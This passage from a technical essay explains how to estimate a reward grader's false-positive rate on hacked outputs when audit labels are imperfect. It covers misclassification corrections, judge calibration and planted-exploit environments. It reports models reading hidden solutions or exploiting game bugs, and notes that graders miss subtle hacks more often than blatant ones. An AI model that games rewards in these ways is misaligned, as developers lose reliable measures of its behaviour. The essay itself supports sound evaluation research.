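In the running example, the auditor labels 288 outputs "hacked" and measures a false-positive rate of 68.4%. The usual 95% interval for a rate *m* measured on *n* outputs is *m* ± 1.96√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*), which gives 68.4% plus or minus 5.4 points. If the auditor labels a million outputs instead, the "hacked" group grows to 28,800 and the interval shrinks to plus or minus 0.5 points. Neither interval comes near the true rate of 10%, and the larger audit is arguably worse because its narrower interval makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

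Dobi and colleagues make the same point about Pinterest's measurements. When label quality is the limiting factor, they improve the labelling instructions and add human checks, because a bigger sample would not make the figure more trustworthy.

Labelling each output several times, however, can make the labels more accurate. If three auditors make independent mistakes at the running example's rates, their majority vote has a false-alarm rate of 0.12% and a miss rate of 2.8%, and the measured false-positive rate falls to 19.1%. Real labellers share some of their mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. At Pinterest, the majority vote of three human reviews had a lower false-alarm rate than a single review, by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another. In one of these areas, a panel of three language models only matched the false-alarm rate of its best members.

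### Subtracting the false alarms

Since *m* = (1 − *w*)*f* + *wt*, an auditor who knew the mislabelled share *w* and the pass rate *t* could calculate the true rate as *f* = (*m* − *wt*)/(1 − *w*). The auditor knows neither, but they can get the same answer from counts and an assumed label false-alarm rate.

Suppose the grader passed *N*₁ of the *N* outputs, and the auditor labelled *H* outputs as hacked, of which *H*₁ had passed. Let *x* be the number of passed outputs that are really hacked. Applied to the passed outputs, the earlier formula for the apparent share of hacks gives *H*₁ = *aN*₁ + (1 − *a* − *b*)*x*, so

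*x* = (*H*₁ − *aN*₁) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

The same reasoning gives (*H* − *aN*) / (1 − *a* − *b*) for the number of hacks in the whole audit set. Dividing one by the other gives the corrected false-positive rate:

*f* = (*H*₁ − *aN*₁) / (*H* − *aN*)

In the running example, this is (197.1 − 188.3) / (288 − 200), or 8.8 / 88, which is exactly 10%.

Each of the two steps is a Rogan-Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation. Pinterest uses the same correction for prevalence. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives the version for a test's accuracy. The formula for *f* above is one minus Sherwin's corrected sensitivity. Sherwin also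 shows that the result is equivalent to the one Gart and Buck published in 1966.

The label miss rate *b* cancels out because the auditor overlooks the same share of hacks among the passed outputs as among all outputs. The auditor therefore needs to know only *a*, provided they catch some hacks. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check customer-transaction agents, includes a case where the judge flagged nothing, so no correction can recover the true rate from its labels.

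### How exactly must the auditor know the false-alarm rate?

This table applies the formula to the same audit with different assumed values of *a*. The real value is 2%.

| Assumed *a* | Apparent false positives left | Apparent hacks left | Corrected false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 103.0 | 188 | 54.8% |
| 1.5% | 55.9 | 138 | 40.5% |
| 1.9% | 18.2 | 98 | 18.6% |
| 2.0% | 8.8 | 88 | 10.0% |
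| 2.1% | −0.6 | 78 | −0.8% |
| 2.5% | −38.3 | 38 | −101% |

The correction subtracts about 188 from about 197, so a small error in the 188 causes a large relative error in the difference. To get within two percentage points of the true rate, the auditor has to estimate *a* at between 1.98% and 2.02%.

Nobody has measured a labeller that precisely. If a more careful reviewer checks 1,000 sound outputs and finds that the auditor mislabelled 20, the 95% interval for *a* runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. Depending on where *a* falls in that interval, the corrected false-positive rate could be 47%, zero or an impossible number. Narrowing the interval enough would take about 1.7 million outputs that the reviewer knows for certain are sound. With far less work, a reviewer that reliable could test the grader directly on about 860 real hacks and measure its false-positive rate to within two percentage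 points. A random sample of about 86,000 outputs would contain that many hacks.

Even if the auditor knows *a* exactly, chance typically changes the number of false alarms among passed outputs by about 14 from one audit of 10,000 outputs to the next, while the remainder the auditor wants to measure is only 8.8. The corrected rate is therefore 10% plus or minus about 28 points, and roughly one audit in four would give a negative number. More labels do reduce this margin, to about 2.8 points with a million outputs and an exactly known *a*.

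Edwards and colleagues' example shows the same weakness in real data. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African health survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, and about four fifths of the variance comes from those 32 people. The corrected figure would be 5.7% if the test had wrongly flagged none of them and −1.0% if it had wrongly flagged two.

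### What a negative estimate means

A negative false-positive rate means that the assumed error rates do not fit the observed data, not that the grader is unusually good. Edwards and colleagues explain that this is true of any result below zero or above one, whatever the true prevalence, and they advise leaving such values out of a sensitivity analysis. If *a* is 2.1%, the auditor should have wrongly flagged about 198 passed outputs, but it flagged only 197 in total. The assumed *a* may be too high, the labels may err differently on passed and failed outputs, or the audit may by chance have had fewer false alarms than usual.

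Some researchers replace an impossible value with the nearest possible one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments make similar points, and sets the corrected share to zero whenever the model flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs. Sherwin's second worked example gives a specificity of 1.00, but the formula gives 1.015 for those inputs. Rounding may be harmless when the excess is that small. But a developer who reads that a grader's corrected false-positive rate is 0% would take it for a finding about the grader, when the correction may have failed.

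The formula also relies on the auditor mislabelling sound outputs as hacks at the same rate whether the grader passed or failed them. Suppose the overall rate is exactly 2%, as the auditor assumes. The corrected false-positive rate is 20.7% if the mislabelling rate among passed sound outputs is 2.1%, and −0.7% if it is 1.9%. If all the mislabelled outputs are ones the grader failed, only the 9 correctly labelled hacks remain among the apparent false positives, and the formula gives −204%.

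Sherwin considers independent errors a reasonable assumption if the two tests work by different mechanisms. Otherwise, the auditor has to estimate label error rates separately for passed and failed outputs and correct each group with its own. The miss rates no longer cancel, so the auditor needs four error rates instead of one. The label error rate for sound outputs that passed still has to be known almost exactly.

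### Corrections for model judges

Recent papers on language-model judges use much of the same mathematics for a different problem. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimate the share of a model's answers that are correct. They adjust a judge's overall score for its error rates on a small, human-labelled calibration set. In simulations with a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, 200 human labels were enough for the 95% intervals to contain the true share about 95% of the time.

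Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth. They assume that people agree or have settled their disagreements, and leave other cases to future work. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's average by the average gap between human and judge labels, has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also calls the human expert an oracle.

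In an audit of a reward grader, the gold labels take the place of these human labels. If people labelled outputs with the running example's error rates, perfectly correcting a cheap judge would give the same estimates as having those people label the full set, namely that 2.9% of outputs are hacked and that the grader passes 68.4% of those. These methods correct for the difference between the judge's labels and the people's, but not for the people's own errors.

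An appendix to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* addresses imperfect human labels. It assigns the human labelers a sensitivity and false-positive rate of their own, and inverts the same equation to recover the true share of correct answers. It also corrects a judge's error rates for mistakes in the human labels, provided the judge and the labelers make mistakes independently. Auditing more outputs cannot remove the uncertainty about the labelers' error rates. If those rates are unknown, one noisy label per output does not determine the true share without further assumptions. The paper's experiments do not test this extension, because they use exam questions with known answers.

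The same paper's main text gives a formula for when calibrating a judge takes fewer trusted labels than checking a random sample directly. If half of all outputs are hacked, calibrating a judge with the running example's error rates takes a quarter as many trusted labels as direct checking to estimate the share of hacks to a given precision. If 1% are hacked, it takes 2.6 times as many as direct checking, and the best plan labels 46 sound outputs for every hack. Dobi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion at Pinterest, where they size their validation budgets by the number of harmless items. Even on ordinary exam questions, calibration saved labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images.

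Lee and colleagues' intervals for real judges were also far too wide for rare events. The intervals extended about 9 to 13 points either way on win rates from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For evaluations with more than two categories, Lee and colleagues suggest merging the rare ones or assuming some structure in the judge's errors. But merging hacks with another category would remove the group that the auditor wants to study.

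Fiedler recommends checking the judge's Youden's index before trusting a correction. This check is sensible but not sufficient when hacks are rare. The labels in the running example have an index of 0.88, well above that of any judge in Fiedler's exam-question study, and the corrected false-positive rate is still almost useless.

### An audit set full of hacks

Raising the prevalence of hacks reduces the share of sound outputs in the group labeled "hacked", which is the source of the error. Suppose half of the 10,000 audited outputs are hacked. The auditor correctly labels 4,500 hacks and mislabels 100 sound outputs as hacked. The grader passed 450 of those hacks and 95 of those sound outputs, so the measured rate is 545 / 4,600, or 11.8%. Only 2.2% of the "hacked" group is now sound, although the labels are no better than before.

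Even 1,000 outputs chosen this way would give an estimate of 11.8% plus or minus 3 points, which is far more useful than an estimate from a million chosen at random. Subtraction also becomes reliable, because assuming that *a* is 1.9%, 2.0% or 2.1% gives corrected rates of 10.1%, 10.0% and 9.9%.

The difficulty is finding the hacks. A random sample would need 500,000 outputs to contain 5,000 of them, so the auditor has to search where hacks are likely or create them.

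Pinterest searches for violations by weighting its sample towards risky items, which makes violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. A similar gain in the running example would raise the share of hacks from 1% to between 6% and 11%. The measured false-positive rate would fall to 32% with 6% hacks and to 23% with 11%.

A hack-rich audit set works only if real hacks that the grader passed are as likely to enter it as those the grader failed. An auditor who looks for hacks among suspiciously high scores will find mostly hacks that passed. If passed hacks are twice as likely to be in the set, even perfect labels would give a false-positive rate of 18.2% when the true rate is 10%. If the auditor instead looks for crude signs of cheating that the grader also catches, failed hacks may be twice as likely to be in the set, and the measured rate would be 5.3%.

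Searching for suspicious outputs also turns up the sound outputs that look most like hacks, which an auditor is more likely to mislabel. Dobi and colleagues warn that label errors can be more common on high-risk content. If the auditor mislabeled 10% of the sound outputs in the half-hacked set as hacks, instead of 2%, the measured rate would be 18.5%.

Reweighting can undo the benefit of a hack-rich audit set. To estimate prevalence, Pinterest weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that the result describes all views and not just risky ones. If an auditor did the same before calculating a false-positive rate, the few sound outputs in the sample, and the false alarms among them, would count in proportion to their share of all outputs. The measured rate would then return to 68.4%.

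### Planted hacks

An auditor can also plant hacks, or opportunities to hack. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) add a small file system to text-based games and hide exploits in it, such as a bug in the game's code or a file containing the solution. A program records whether the model uses an exploit, so nobody has to judge the model's behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to command-line tasks.

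For the planted exploits, this nearly eliminates labelling mistakes, although people can still dispute what counts as a hack. Roth and colleagues count any reading of the hidden solution as a hack, even if the model could have won without it. The program also cannot flag exploits that nobody planted.

The more serious question is whether planted hacks resemble natural ones. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models and found that the mix of hacks depends heavily on which opportunities are available. On average, models read the hidden solution in 12.7% of runs and exploited the bug in 34.8%. GPT-5.4 never read the solution but exploited the bug in 28% of runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast read the solution in 56.3% and exploited the bug in 32%. These figures measure how often models hack, not how often a grader catches them, but a grader may catch some kinds of hack much more often than others, so the choice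 of planted hacks can determine the measured rate.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the grader passes 55% of subtle hacks and 5% of blatant ones, and that one natural hack in ten is subtle. The true false-positive rate is 10%. Even with perfect labels, an audit set containing only blatant hacks would give 5%, and one with equal numbers of each would give 30%. Separate rates for each kind would be correct in either set, but combining the rates requires knowing how common each kind is in real outputs.

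Checking the planted hacks for realism does not fully solve this. Three engineers reviewed the coding sessions that Deshpande and colleagues generated and rejected more of them in subjective categories, so the final set may lean towards hacks that people find easy to recognise.

### The natural prevalence is still missing

A hack-rich audit set cannot show what share of rewarded outputs are hacked. That share depends on how often the model hacks in normal use, whereas the auditor chose to make half of the audit set hacked outputs.

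The auditor needs a random sample to fill the gap, but false alarms again inflate its count of hacks. Combining the sample's apparent prevalence of 2.9% with the hack-rich set's false-positive rate of 11.8% gives an estimate that 0.37% of rewarded outputs are hacked. The true share is 0.11%, but the estimate is still much closer than the 2.1% from the random sample alone.

Subtraction is more useful here than it was for the false-positive rate. If the auditor assumes *a* is 1.9% or 2.1%, the corrected prevalence is 1.1% or 0.9%. If the corrected hack-rich audit gives a false-positive rate of 10%, an estimated 0.12% or 0.09% of rewarded outputs are hacked. But if the auditor knows *a* only from the check of 1,000 sound outputs, the corrected prevalence could be anything from zero to 1.8%.

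### What an audit report should state

A reader who sees only "false-positive rate: 68.4%" cannot tell whether the grader or the labels are to blame. To make the figure possible to judge, the auditor should report:

- The number of outputs for each combination of verdict and label, so that readers can see the denominator and try their own corrections.
- How the outputs entered the audit set, whether the grader's verdict affected their selection, and how common hacks are in a random sample.
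- The label false-alarm and miss rates, separately for passed and failed outputs, with the number of outputs behind each rate. An overall agreement rate is not enough.
- How the auditor established the truth when measuring those rates, whether the labellers saw the grader's verdict, and whether the labels and the grader share a model, tests or reference solutions.
- Results for each kind of hack, and whether the hacks were natural or planted.
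- The corrected rate over a plausible range of label error rates, with any impossible values left visible.

*From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of people reviewing alarms from industrial machinery, reports a range in this way. It assumes that reviewers wrongly confirm 5% to 10% of false alarms in clear-cut groups and 15% to 30% in a group with many hard cases, then shows how the results change across these ranges. Upper and lower bounds, or a Bayesian analysis like those in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, can also show how uncertain the estimate remains. For the running example's random sample, if the false-alarm rate is checked on 1,000 sound outputs, a range that reflects this uncertainty would put the grader's false-positive rate between zero and nearly 50%.
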